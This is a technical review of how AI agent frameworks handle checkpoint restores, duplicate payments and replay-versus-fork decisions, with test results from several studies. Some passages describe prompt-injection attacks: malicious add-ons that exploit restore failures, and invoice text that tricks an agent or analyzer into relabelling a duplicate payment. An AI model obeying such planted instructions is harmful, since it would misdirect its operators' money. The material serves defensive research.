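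LangChain tells developers that the rerun after the last answer is intentional. A reply in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* says the same and adds that a node's code has no supported way to check whether it is resuming after a pause. LangGraph sets an internal flag when a node resumes, but it also sets the flag when it retries a node after an error, so a developer who relied on it could mistake a retry for a manager's answer.

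### Five frameworks, crashed and resumed

Bug reports rarely establish what a framework did. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks directly, using the versions current in July 2026. In most of the tests, ordinary Python code made the decisions that a model would normally make. The code always made the same decisions, so any repeated action in these tests had to come from the framework and not from a change in a model's wording.

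Khan stored the count of actions separately from the state that the frameworks save and restore. In many tests, the count was in a separate database that survived the crash. Some crashes were errors raised by the code. In others, Khan killed the whole process at a fixed point, such as just after LangGraph saved a result, and resumed the run in a new process.

| Framework and feature | What developers are told | What happened in the test |
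|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, restoring a checkpoint | Completed work does not run again | A completed method ran again |
| CrewAI, saving state with "@persist" | No rule about repetition | A completed method ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows, waiting for an answer inside a step | The earlier part of the step runs again | It ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows, asking and answering in separate steps | Only steps in progress restart | The completed step did not run again |
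| LangGraph, resuming after a pause for approval | Successful work does not run again | It did not run again |
| LangGraph, resuming after a crash | Successful work does not run again | It ran again, although LangGraph had saved its result |

In the CrewAI tests, a program had two methods that each added to a saved counter and took an action outside the framework. The first added 1 and the second added 10, so an uninterrupted run ended at 11. Khan let the first method finish, made the second fail, and resumed the program.

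With "@persist", CrewAI restored the counter at 1 and ran the first method again, so the run ended at 12. With a checkpoint, the first method also ran twice, but the run ended at the expected 11. CrewAI had rebuilt the counter from its starting value, so the second run of the method replaced the first in the framework's records. If the method had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, and a developer who tested recovery by inspecting CrewAI's state would have missed the duplicate charge.

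These tests used flows, CrewAI's format for event-driven programs. CrewAI's most explicit promise to skip completed tasks applies to crews, its teams of agents. Khan had not yet tested crews because that requires a live model. The result therefore does not show whether restored crews repeat completed tasks.

LlamaIndex Workflows, a framework for programs made of separate steps, behaved as its makers describe. They tell developers who wait for an answer inside a step to "make any preceding work safe to re-execute", and the work before the wait did run twice. Developers can avoid this by putting the request and the response in different steps. Khan then restored the same snapshot twice, answering yes in one run and no in the other, and each run followed the answer it was given.

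The LangGraph result is more troubling because LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks, and developers are likely to rely on it to reuse them. It did so after a pause for approval, but after a crash it ran the tasks again. Khan tested a workflow of two tasks that saved data five times, and killed the process after each save. Completed work ran again every time except after the last save, when the workflow had already finished.

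The cause of the interruption also mattered when two branches ran in parallel. If one branch raised an error and LangGraph retried within the same process, it kept the finished branch's result, but if the process had died, it ran the finished branch again. LangChain advises developers to put payments and similar actions in tasks, but this may be less effective at preventing repeats after a crash than after a pause.

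Khan found the same behavior whether LangGraph kept its checkpoints in memory, in a SQLite file or on a PostgreSQL server, so a more reliable database would not prevent the duplicate. According to Khan's reading of the source code, the behavior comes from the part of LangGraph that runs the workflow rather than the part that stores checkpoints.

Khan ran narrower tests on two other frameworks. After a crash in the middle of a node, Pydantic-graph did not repeat a completed action, but only because it could not load the file it had written and so could not resume. When Khan killed the process between nodes, the run resumed and finished correctly. AutoGen AgentChat, which leaves developers to store saved state themselves, repeated nothing when Khan restored the same state twice, and it rejected state that Khan had tampered with.

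### A changed answer that LangGraph ignored

In another LangGraph test, Khan answered yes to an approval request, then returned to the same checkpoint and answered no. LangGraph saved the second answer but continued with the first.

Khan repeated this test with real models, using an agent that charged an amount after a person approved it. On the second visit to the checkpoint, the person changed the decision, but the tool charged the original amount again. This happened in all 80 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A better model would not have helped, because LangGraph never passed on the new decision.

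LangChain describes returning to an old checkpoint as a way both to repeat a run and to start a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can do both correctly if requests do not specify which one the caller wants. Even so, a manager who goes back to refuse a payment would hardly expect it to go through a second time.

Ordinary approvals worked in the live tests. In 40 runs with each Claude model, the agent acted once after approval, and sending the approval again after the run had finished had no effect. Even with no failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

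### One approval, several processes

Sending an approval twice is harmless if the first run has already finished. Khan also tested having several processes resume the same LangGraph run at almost the same time. This could happen if a manager clicks a button twice and the company's system sends the clicks to different servers, or if a messaging service resends a message presumed lost.

In Khan's first test, two processes shared a database, and both carried out the approved action in all ten runs. Each process had loaded the same checkpoint and found the approval request still open. The action before the approval happened only once, so the whole workflow had not restarted. LangGraph's final state recorded only one of the two branches, so the duplicate was again visible only outside the framework.

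Khan then varied the number of processes (2, 3, 4, 8 or 16), the spread of their arrival times (from none to 25 milliseconds) and the database (two kinds), and ran each of the 40 combinations ten times. In 36 combinations every process acted in every run, and in the other four at least 93% did. The approvals authorized 400 actions in total, but the processes carried out 2,628 of a possible 2,640. With 16 processes arriving together, one approval produced 16 actions in every run.

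The arrival times could differ by much more if the approved step was slow. Khan had four processes resume one run and made the step wait before carrying out its action. The table gives the average share of the four processes that carried out the action. If only one had acted each time, as intended, the share would have been 25%.

| Delay before the action | All arrive together | 0.1 s spread | 0.5 s spread | 1 s spread | 3 s spread |
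|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

LangGraph does not durably record an approval as used until the approved step finishes, so any process that arrives before then can use it too. Agent steps often wait for a model or an outside service, which makes them slow. If a step waits 30 seconds for a model before it pays an invoice, a second copy of the approval that arrives 20 seconds after the first will probably cause a second payment.

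Both processes can act even when they run on different computers. Khan placed one next to the database server and the other on a distant machine, where each database query took about 450 milliseconds. When the approved step took five seconds, both acted in all ten runs. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the distant process always arrived too late and did nothing, as expected from the timing results.

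This happens because LangGraph checks an approval and marks it as used in separate operations. Khan's repair, called REMIT, combines the two into one indivisible step, and in the same tests it let only one process act. Khan's test action was an entry in a ledger that accepted every request, so the results show how many attempts were made, not how many payments a bank would make if it recognized the repeats.

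### How far to trust the conformance tests

Khan is the study's only author and also developed the repair. The test programs and detailed results are private until publication, so other researchers cannot yet easily check whether the tests measure what Khan describes, although reviewers can request access and anyone can install the REMIT package. Khan got the same results when running the tests on separate computers, but this is not an independent replication.

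An incident Khan discloses makes outside checking more important. A results file that was supposed to come from a second machine was a copy of the first machine's file with the machine's name changed. The match had not looked suspicious because the second run was meant to produce matching results. Khan's checks now reject results from different machines that have the same timestamp.

The main LangGraph findings are still specific enough for another developer to test in an afternoon. Several began as other people's bug reports, which makes them more credible. But this also means Khan tested cases where failure was already likely, so the number of failed tests is not a measure of how often a typical program fails.

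The results apply to particular versions. LangGraph used the old answer in all five versions that Khan tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. Two bugs that made it repeat completed work after a pause appeared in the 1.1 series and were gone in 1.2.9. CrewAI repeated completed work in every tested release that offered checkpoint restores, up to 24 July 2026. But Khan's detailed CrewAI tests used version 1.15.2, and by August CrewAI's documentation had reached version 1.15.16. Developers should run a crash test on the version they use instead of assuming that these failures or successes still hold.

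### Five kinds of failure in benchmark runs

Wu and colleagues measured how often restores go wrong in tasks that nobody had designed to fail. They ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for 1,735 runs with the model DeepSeek-v4. The 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench involved work such as programming and system configuration, and the 106 from AgentBench involved shell commands, databases or a simulated household.

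They looked for five kinds of failure. A single run can have several of them, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Failure | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something inside the agent system that later steps need, and it comes back in a different version | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent saved state | The checkpoint covers the relevant parts, but the restored versions come from different moments and do not fit together | 489 (28.2%) |
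| Changed outside state | Something outside the system that the saved state depends on has changed since the checkpoint | 198 (11.4%) |
| Divergent re-execution | The agent repeats its steps from the same starting point but gets a different result | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| Forgotten external effect | A lasting action remains in the outside world, but the restored agent has no record of it | 40 (2.3%) |

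Wu and colleagues illustrate missing internal state with an agent that checks a deployment file. The agent saves the note "validated" in its framework but does not save the file. A crash destroys the agent's temporary workspace, and the replacement workspace contains an older version of the file. The agent finds the note and deploys the older version, which nobody has checked.

Restoring files and conversation from different points in time can lead to a similar mistake, even when the checkpoints cover both. Suppose an agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a user then restores the file from before the repair but the conversation from after the tests, the agent may submit the vulnerable version.

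### How the researchers identified a failure

After each run, an automated analyzer identified which files, records and decisions later steps depended on, and a checker looked for possible failures. A third program then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own recovery feature and tested whether these failures occurred. To test for divergent re-execution, it repeated the later steps three times.

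The analyzer had to mark which differences were "security-relevant" before the restore, which prevented it from adjusting its judgment to the outcome. But Wu and colleagues defined the term very broadly, counting any piece of state that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. If a restored agent lost a configuration file and could no longer compile a program, that would count even if no attacker could benefit. The 67.2% and 67.7% rates are therefore much closer to rates of unreliable recovery than to rates of exploitable weaknesses.

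The method also gave the agent several chances to diverge. If one different result in three attempts counted as divergence, and each attempt had the same independent chance of differing, a chance of about 31% per attempt would produce the reported rate. A random checkpoint can also be much older than the latest one, which a framework would normally load after a crash, so the results probably apply more to users who rewind by many steps than to automatic recovery.

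Wu and colleagues reviewed all the runs by hand. Overall, 98.7% of the failures their programs had reported were correct, and the programs missed almost none. However, the programs found only 90% of the forgotten external effects, so the true number is probably about 44 instead of 40. The review confirms that the programs applied the definitions accurately, but the definition of "security-relevant" is still just as broad.

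### Why forgotten effects were rare

Forgotten external effects, the failure behind the double payment, were rare because few benchmark tasks acted on outside services. Most tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments.

By contrast, every workflow in Wu and colleagues' ordering experiment made a lasting change, and more than 93% of them failed. For an agent that pays invoices all day, 2.3% probably underestimates the share of restores from a random checkpoint that would leave out a completed action. If the agent makes a payment every few minutes, nearly every restore that rewinds it by an hour will leave some payments out of its record.

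### What the 30 attacks add

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could exploit the failures they had found. They built an attack for each of 30 sampled failures, and all 30 attacks succeeded. The attacker had supplied the agent with a malicious add-on containing instructions, as in the attack on Hermes.

If the sample was random, this result suggests that an attacker with the same access could exploit at least 88% of the failures (the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval). This makes the broad definition harder to dismiss as a labeling problem. But the researchers already knew which checkpoint to restore and what would go wrong, which an outsider would have to discover. They also don't break the 30 attacks down by type of failure or describe how much harm each could do, and changing the outcome of a benchmark task is much less serious than stealing money.

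### Why the figures do not rank the frameworks

The rates differ greatly between the five systems. Each percentage below is a share of that system's 347 runs.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved state | Changed outside state | Divergent re-execution | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
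| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

Some differences come from what each system saves. E2B saves full copies, so nothing inside the sandbox was missing or inconsistent. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save files, and often lost track of them. Only Hermes and Cline had inconsistent saved state, because they can restore files and the conversation to different points in time.

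Other differences come from how Wu and colleagues set up the tests, and they warn against reading the results as a security ranking. They chose to snapshot E2B after every tool call. They ran LangGraph and CrewAI with one general workflow for all tasks, but a developer would normally design a workflow for the job, which would change where the checkpoints fall. They attribute CrewAI's 0% for changed outside state to a checkpoint at the start of the task, before the agent had relied on anything outside, but elsewhere they say CrewAI saves after each completed task. Under either description, the score depends on when the checkpoint was taken and does not show that CrewAI checks whether the outside world has changed.

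The conformance tests would be an equally poor basis for a ranking. Pydantic-graph avoided duplicates only because it failed to resume, which would leave a task such as paying an invoice unfinished. Whether LlamaIndex Workflows repeated earlier work depended on how the developer had arranged the steps. Khan also tested LangGraph far more thoroughly than AutoGen, and a framework may have few recorded failures because it was tested less.

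No one can calculate from these studies how many real companies have paid twice. That would require knowing how often agents in use resume from a checkpoint, how many lasting actions they have taken since that checkpoint, and how many outside services recognize the repeats. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey commissioned by Kore.ai in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Those figures cover failures of every kind, so they can't be used to work out how many involved a restore.

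A company can learn more about its exposure from what its agent does than from which framework it uses. A coding agent that works only in a disposable sandbox may often recover badly from a crash but never charge anyone twice. A LangGraph agent that pays suppliers needs to be tested with a crash between the payment and the next checkpoint, and with two processes receiving the same approval.

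## Replay or fork: deciding what a repeated call means

When a restored agent sends a call that it already made before the restore, the harness has to decide whether the call is the old action again or a new decision. If it is the old action, the harness should return the recorded result and send nothing, which is replay in the strict sense. If it is a new decision, the harness should open a separate branch of the run, called a fork, and get a new authorization before sending the call.

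Suppose the agent paid a supplier $500, and after a restore it asks the bank to pay the same supplier $500. The right response depends on the intent of the caller, the person or program that started the restore.

| What the caller wanted | Harness returns the recorded result | Harness sends the call as a new action |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the interrupted payment | Correct: the supplier has $500 | Duplicate: the supplier has $1,000 |
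| Pay a second installment of $500 | New decision ignored: the supplier has $500 and is still owed $500 | Correct: the supplier has $1,000, under two authorizations |

An ignored decision can look like a success. The agent receives a genuine confirmation from the bank and reports the installment as paid, but the confirmation is for the earlier payment.

The reason for a restore helps show whether a repeated call is a replay or a new request. After a crash, nobody has made a new decision, so automatic recovery should normally treat repeated calls as replays. This default prevents a supplier from getting a second payment by crashing the agent.

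The harness has to decide separately for each action whether it is new or a replay, because a user who rewinds to change something has made a new decision, but often about only part of the run. Suppose that in the past hour the agent paid an invoice and emailed a customer, and the user rewinds to have the email rewritten. The harness would pay the invoice again if it treated every action after the rewind as new, and would never send the corrected email if it treated every action as a replay.

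### Why LangGraph keeps the old answer

Issue 6663 in LangGraph's public bug tracker concerns the failure from Khan's tests in which a person went back to an approval request and changed their answer, but LangGraph continued with the original answer.

LangGraph stores each answer with the checkpoint where the question arose. When a later request names the same checkpoint, LangGraph uses the stored answer instead of the new one. Khan traced this to the code that prepares a step to run and considers it a side effect of a deliberate design. A message that arrives twice therefore leads to the same answer both times, and a person can't change the outcome by sending a different message.

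Khan tested this explanation by recording predictions for four more cases before running them. One prediction was that three different answers sent to one checkpoint would all lead to the outcome of the first. Another was that two separate approval requests would each keep their own first answer. All four predictions were correct.

Developers have run into the same behavior by accident. In *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume with a different value?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer describes a chatbot that paused for each user message. The developer sent "What is 1 + 1", then went back to the checkpoint and sent "What is 2+2" instead, but the model still replied that 1+1 = 2. Another user explained that LangGraph reads the stored answer first and suggested labeling the new answer with the ID of the question. The developer tried this and got the old message again.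 Khan also found that labeling answers made no difference.

This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but with a payment LangGraph makes both errors in the table. It ignores the new decision and still runs the step again, so the tool in Khan's live tests charged the original amount a second time.

LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in LangGraph 1.1, released in March, to stop replays from reusing stale answers, but Khan still got the old answer when testing a later version. The fix may not cover the way Khan returned to the checkpoint. According to LangChain's guide to time travel, returning to an earlier checkpoint makes LangGraph ask the question again, and the person then answers in a separate request. Khan and the developer on the forum instead sent the new answer and the checkpoint's address together.

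A developer can avoid the ambiguity with LangGraph's `update_state` function. It creates a new checkpoint that branches off from the old one, and it can write the new answer there as if the approval step had returned it. LangGraph then continues from the new checkpoint, with no stored answer to use instead. This settles which answer LangGraph uses, but the new branch can still repeat a payment that the first branch made.

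### How ACRFence would decide

ACRFence, the defense that Zheng and colleagues propose, compares calls to choose between replay and fork. It sits between the agent and its tools, for example as a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It records each irreversible call in an effect log, with the tool's name, the arguments, and the run and branch identifiers. ACRFence collects information about the agent's environment through the operating system, so developers don't have to modify the agent framework.

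After a restore, a language model called the analyzer compares each new call with the logged one. It has to separate fields that normally vary between runs, such as request IDs and timestamps, from fields that reflect the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the two calls mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the recorded response without contacting the service. Otherwise, it blocks the new call, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork with a new branch identifier. If the new call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent beforehand.

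A warning about a spent credential is weaker than a block, because an employee who has rewound the agent to misuse an old approval can tell it to continue. The approval service still has to refuse the credential.

Suppose the log contains a $500 payment to a supplier, with the reference 7f3a. The responses below to four later calls are inferred from the published description, not observed in a test.

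| Call after the restore | ACRFence's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to the same supplier, reference c21e | Returns the first confirmation | Correct if the agent is finishing the interrupted payment |
| $500 to a different payee | Blocks the call until somebody opens a fork | Stops a mistaken or hijacked payment, but delays one that is really due |
| $450 to the same supplier | Blocks the call until somebody opens a fork | Prevents an automatic second payment |
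| $500 to the same supplier, reference c21e, for a second installment | Returns the first confirmation | Wrong: the installment remains unpaid |

The simulated bank accepted the new reference number in all ten of Zheng and colleagues' trials, but the analyzer should detect that the amount and payee are the same.

The person who authorizes a fork needs to see the earlier log entry as well as the $450 request. The supplier may have corrected the invoice from $500 to $450 after the agent paid it. In that case, approving the request would bring the total paid to $950, when the company should be asking for $50 back. Someone who saw only the new request and the corrected invoice would have no reason to refuse.

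The analyzer can't always rely on the type of field either. An ID is disposable if the model invented it for this request, but an order number or a customer's account number identifies what the agent is acting on. A timestamp may record when the agent sent a message, or it may be the hour for which the agent is booking a surgeon.

After a restore, an agent that pays ten suppliers may pay them in a different order, so its first call may not match the first entry in the log. If ACRFence compares calls by position, it blocks a harmless repeat. If it searches the whole log, it can find the right entry, but it needs a rule for calls that match nothing, because the agent still has to pay the suppliers it had not reached before the crash. Zheng and colleagues do not describe how ACRFence chooses the log entry to compare or recognizes ordinary new calls.

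Counting requests could help with the second installment. If the log contains one $500 payment and the restored agent requests two, the harness could match one request to the log and treat the other as new. But if a user who knows about the first payment rewinds the agent and tells it to make only the second, the harness would match that single request to the log and pay nothing. Counting can also cause a duplicate payment if the restored agent repeats its own request after a timeout, because the harness may treat the repeat as another installment.

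### Why no rule can separate identical calls

Khan proves that this error is unavoidable as long as an old request and a new one can look identical. The proof concerns answers to an approval request, but the same reasoning applies to payments and other tool calls.

Suppose a manager answers yes to a $500 payment, the framework makes it, and then a second yes to the same request arrives. The messaging service may have delivered the manager's message twice, in which case the framework should do nothing. Or the manager may have deliberately gone back to run the step again with the same answer, in which case the framework should open a branch and pay again. Assume the two cases differ only in the manager's intention, and that everything the framework can observe is identical, including its saved state, every message it has received and the time on its clock. A framework that follows fixed rules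 will respond the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Choosing at random does not help. If the framework pays again with probability *r*, it is right about the new decision with probability *r* and right about the duplicate message with probability 1 − *r* at most. Hence

$$P(\text{correct for a retry}) + P(\text{correct for a fork}) \le 1$$

and at least one of the two probabilities is 50% or lower. A more intelligent program has the same problem, because the missing information isn't in anything it receives.

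The lemma assumes that neither the message nor its metadata distinguishes the two cases. It doesn't apply if the message carries an idempotency key, or a request ID that stays the same when a message arrives twice and changes with each new decision. The lemma also assumes that both cases can occur. If the messaging system never delivers duplicates, the framework can treat every second answer as a fork. If a company forbids rerunning a step with the same answer, the framework can treat every identical answer as a retry.

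The lemma doesn't justify LangGraph's behavior in issue 6663, and Khan says explicitly that it isn't meant to explain that behavior. A refusal that follows an approval can't be a duplicate of the approval, but a different answer doesn't always call for a new branch. If two managers receive the same approval request and one refuses just after the other has approved it, the late refusal should probably not start another run. Doing nothing and opening a branch for the new answer are both defensible, but charging again on the old answer is not.

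The lemma also limits what ACRFence can achieve by comparing content. If a restored agent sends $500 to the same supplier with nothing to identify the installment, the call is the same whether it repeats the old payment or makes a new one. If the user has just written "now pay the second half", an analyzer that can read the conversation will probably recognize a new decision. But it has to infer the caller's intention from evidence that may be incomplete or misleading, and it has no such evidence when the user has only pressed a button.

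A harness that cannot tell can at least choose the cheaper error. Let *p* be the probability that a matching call is a new decision, *s* the cost of wrongly skipping it and *d* the cost of a duplicate. Returning the recorded result has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,s < (1-p)\,d$$

Suppose that one matching call in 50 is a wanted second payment, that a missed payment costs $300 in late fees, and that recovering a duplicate costs $100 in staff time. Returning the old result then costs $6 per call on average, and sending the payment costs $98. Asking a person is better still if it costs less than $6. For an urgent alert to a hospital, a missed call could do so much harm that sending a possible duplicate may be the better choice.

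### What a fork marker adds

A fork marker is information attached to a request to identify it as a new decision. Khan accepts as a marker a number that distinguishes one answer at a checkpoint from the next, an explicit flag, or an address that the documentation reserves for creating branches.

LangGraph's checkpoint ID comes close to such an address, but callers can also use it to repeat a run, so a framework can't tell from the ID what they intend.

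Khan tried two repairs for issue 6663. The first stored every new answer under its own key, which had no effect because LangGraph selects the answer without calling the storage software. The second removed the stored answer from the data that LangGraph loads whenever a caller names an old checkpoint. LangGraph then used the new answer, and each branch carried out its action once, with the right value. A stray answer sent to the run's ordinary address still had no effect. This repair uses the address to distinguish a fork from a replay, which is less reliable when one graph runs inside another. Khan tested an explicit flag for that case, and it also worked.

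A yes-or-no flag is not quite enough when the network can deliver messages twice. If a manager opens one new branch and the messaging service duplicates the request, both copies have the flag, and the framework can't tell whether the manager wanted one branch or two. The lemma then applies to the flagged requests. Giving each new branch its own identifier avoids this, because copies of a request share an identifier and a second branch has a different one.

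DBOS is a workflow engine that records progress in a database so that a run can resume after a crash. It offers forking as a separate operation. A developer calls a function and specifies the earlier run and the step where the new branch should start. Khan answered an approval request differently in the original run and in the fork. Each branch acted once on its own answer, and DBOS did not repeat the steps before the fork. A duplicate answer sent to a completed run had no effect.

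LangGraph has also been moving toward clearer distinctions. In nested graphs, it could apply a new answer to the end of the original run after someone had gone back to an earlier interrupt. In April 2026, *fix: time travel when going back to interrupt node* (Runkle, 2026) proposed that LangGraph write a checkpoint labeled "fork" as soon as someone goes back, so that the next answer applies to that branch.

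According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20 came out on 5 November with a separate ID for each of a task's questions and a strict mode that rejects stale answers. Rejecting a stale answer is much safer than silently charging someone based on it, but it doesn't open a branch, so a manager who has changed the decision still needs a way to request one. It is unclear from the one-line release note whether a deliberate second answer to an old checkpoint counts as stale.

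An outside approval system can supply the marker instead. LangChain recommends that the agent submit the job to that system, save the job's identifier, and pause in a separate step. When the agent resumes, it should check the job's status and, if approval is still pending, pause again without submitting another job. If the user wants to change the request, the agent must submit a new job, because an answer that resumes the old job cannot change what was requested. The old identifier then still refers to the old decision, regardless of what the agent remembers after a restore.

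The marker also has to come from someone entitled to make the new decision. If the restored model can set it, an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice might cause the model to label a repeated payment as a fork. The harness should create the branch identifier only after a person or an approval service has authorized the branch.

### One action per branch or one in total

Khan defines exactly-once separately for each branch. A fork is a deliberate request to run part of the work again, so an action after the fork point may happen once in every branch. Suppose a developer forks an agent before it rents a server, in order to compare two website designs. Each design needs its own server, so a rule that allowed only one rental would prevent the comparison.

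An invoice is different, because the company owes the money only once, however many branches explore ways to pay it. If *n*ᵦ is the number of times branch *b* pays the invoice, the two rules are

$$n_b \le 1 \text{ for every branch } b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_b n_b \le 1$$

With five branches, the rule on the left allows five payments of $500, and the rule on the right allows one. Khan recommends adding an idempotency key at the outside service when even requested repeats are unacceptable. The harness must derive that key from the invoice or installment. If the key includes the branch identifier, every branch gets a different key and the bank accepts all five payments.

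A cap sometimes has to cover different actions. In a tutorial by the database company Aerospike, a customer reports broken headphones and asks for a refund. The agent resolves the ticket as a refund, but the customer then says they would prefer a replacement. The developer forks from the checkpoint where the agent had already identified the order, so the agent doesn't have to ask for the order number again.

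If the original branch had already paid the refund, the new branch would send a replacement as well. A duplicate check would miss this because a refund and a shipment are different calls. The company needs to limit each order to one remedy, using a record that both branches check. The new branch would then find the refund and either cancel it, if the payment service still allows that, or ask a person what to do.

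A cap matters even more when somebody abuses the fork feature. An employee who can open ten branches without new authorization can have an agent make ten payments without breaking the per-branch rule. The approval ledger designed by Xu and colleagues would prevent this if all the branches relied on the same confirmation, because it counts agents' total uses of that confirmation. A genuine second payment would need a new confirmation, and that confirmation also makes it a new decision.

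### Errors, deception and outdated results

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not the defense. They present no implementation of ACRFence and leave the analyzer's accuracy and overhead to future work. The design is a plausible way to handle changed reference numbers, but the paper doesn't show that it would have stopped the ten duplicate payments.

A useful evaluation would report separately how often the analyzer mistakes a new decision for a repeat and how often it mistakes a repeat for a new decision. If 98 of 100 test calls are repeats, an analyzer that labels every call "same" is 98% accurate but misses both new decisions. The test would also have to include identical calls made with different intentions. Without a clue in the context, the analyzer could only guess on these, so leaving them out would make comparison by content look more reliable than it is.

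An attacker can try to influence the comparison, a risk that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A supplier might write "separate from the earlier payment" on an invoice, and the model might copy this into the description of the repeated payment. If this wording leads the analyzer to classify the call as different, ACRFence still blocks the payment until somebody opens a fork, so the supplier also has to deceive whoever authorizes the fork. A person who sees the earlier entry has a fair chance of noticing the duplicate. But Zheng and colleagues do not specify who may create the new branch identifier. If the agent may create it, the same wording could lead the agent to do so.

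The opposite deception makes a new call look like an old one, which can prevent the new action. For example, someone who wants to delay a payment to a competitor could make it look like an earlier payment. The agent would then receive the old confirmation and report success without sending any money.

Developers can do without the analyzer for their most dangerous tools. A payment has few fields, and a developer can specify in advance that the invoice, installment, payee and amount identify it. Ordinary code can then compare those fields and ignore the text in the description. Zheng and colleagues chose a language model to avoid writing such rules for every tool and to cover new tools automatically. That reason is good for a company with hundreds of tools but weak for one whose agent mainly pays invoices. Developers can also combine the two methods, using fixed rules for payments and deletions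 and a model for the rest.

Even a correct decision to replay can give the agent outdated information. Suppose the agent rented a server on Friday and a colleague deleted it on Saturday. On Monday a user restores Friday's checkpoint, and the agent asks for the server again. The harness recognizes the call and returns Friday's response, which contains the deleted server's address. If the cloud provider has since assigned that address to someone else, the agent may send them customer data.

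How quickly a result becomes outdated depends on what it contains. A bank's confirmation of a payment made on Friday stays accurate, but the account balance in the same response may be wrong within minutes. A temporary password in a saved result may have expired. ACRFence logs only irreversible calls, so a request that just reads a balance would go to the bank and return the current figure.

The harness can return the recorded result with its original date. The agent should then check the current state before relying on that result. LangChain also recommends this check after a long pause. If Friday's server is gone, renting another is a new decision, and the agent needs new authorization.

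## Runtime designs that keep actions and restored state consistent

ACRFence exists only as a design, but developers can already run several other systems that handle part of the problem. Some return recorded results when an agent resumes, some delay an action until the task is nearly finished, some correct it afterward, and some control whether a restore can proceed.

### Recorded results

Temporal is a widely used engine for durable execution, which lets programs survive a crash without losing completed work. A developer divides the program into workflow code, which decides what happens next, and activities, which handle all interaction with external systems. Temporal's server records the result of every finished activity in a history. For example, when an activity pays a $500 invoice, the server adds the bank's confirmation to that history.

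After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the first line. If the code asks for an activity whose result is already in the history, Temporal returns that result instead of running the activity again. When the code reaches the end of the history, it is back where it stopped and continues normally.

This works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning that it makes the same requests in the same order every time. Suppose the code reads the machine's clock, pays invoices before 5 p.m. and emails a manager after that. The first run paid at 4:55, but during recovery at 5:05 the code requests an email where the history has a payment. Temporal detects the mismatch and reports an error. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, developers call the model inside an activity. Temporal records the output, so a recovered agent gets back the same payment request with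 the same reference number.

The process can still die after the bank commits the payment but before Temporal records the result. The history then contains no result, so Temporal normally runs the activity again, and the bank has to recognize the idempotency key to avoid paying twice. An activity that both pays and fetches a receipt has the same weakness as the LangGraph node that paid twice.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, log results too, but for an agent that goes back on purpose. AgentRewind records the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls and their results, and every change to the files in the agent's working directory. Each checkpoint pairs the agent's context *c* with the files *s* at the same moment:

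$$d_t = (c_t,\ s_t)$$

In AgentRewind, an agent that decides it is stuck picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the context and files together and adds the summary to the context. It takes everything before the checkpoint from its log, so tool calls made before the checkpoint don't run again.

This protection covers only actions taken before the checkpoint the agent returns to. Suppose the agent pays a supplier at step 20 and later rewinds to step 10. The supplier still has the money, and the log does not stop the agent from paying again. If the agent had rewound only to step 30, the payment would still be in its history. Zhuang and colleagues state that a rewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. The summary might mention the payment, but the model writes it mainly to record failed ideas and alternative strategies.

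Restoring context and files together does prevent a different failure, seen in the Hermes attack by Wu and colleagues, where a rollback left the agent with infected files and a clean scan result. AgentRewind would restore both to the same point. The error could still return if the model had written "the files passed the scan" in the summary.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks with two models. Agents completed more tasks with AgentRewind than when they continued from the current state, started over with notes from earlier attempts, or had a safety model review each action. This is good evidence that rewinding helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, but the score counts completed requirements, so a duplicate payment would not affect it.

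REMIT, Khan's repair for LangGraph, works underneath the framework, where LangGraph reads and writes its checkpoints. It keeps an append-only effect log. It also has an optional approval gate, which uses a database that all the processes share. The first process to claim an approval in that database may resume the run, and the gate rejects the others before any node runs. In Khan's tests, the gate let only one process act.

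The gate protects the approval record as well as the money. Suppose two processes use the same approval and the bank recognizes the second payment as a repeat. The supplier receives the intended $500, but the agent has used one human decision twice. Khan counts this as a failure even though the bank's ledger is correct, because an auditor would find the approval trail wrong.

Khan used software to check an abstract model of the rules for resuming, covering 7.4 million distinct states. Khan also verified the small part of REMIT that decides what to skip and what to run again. The verified code matches the shipped code line for line, but the proof does not cover the rest of the package or the compiled program. REMIT cannot determine what a bank did with a request whose confirmation was lost. Khan treats such a payment as made and relies on idempotency keys to make retries safe.

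### Holding actions back

An agent that restarts after a crash cannot repeat an email it has not sent yet. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a layer between an agent and its tools. Its example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails the traveler a confirmation.

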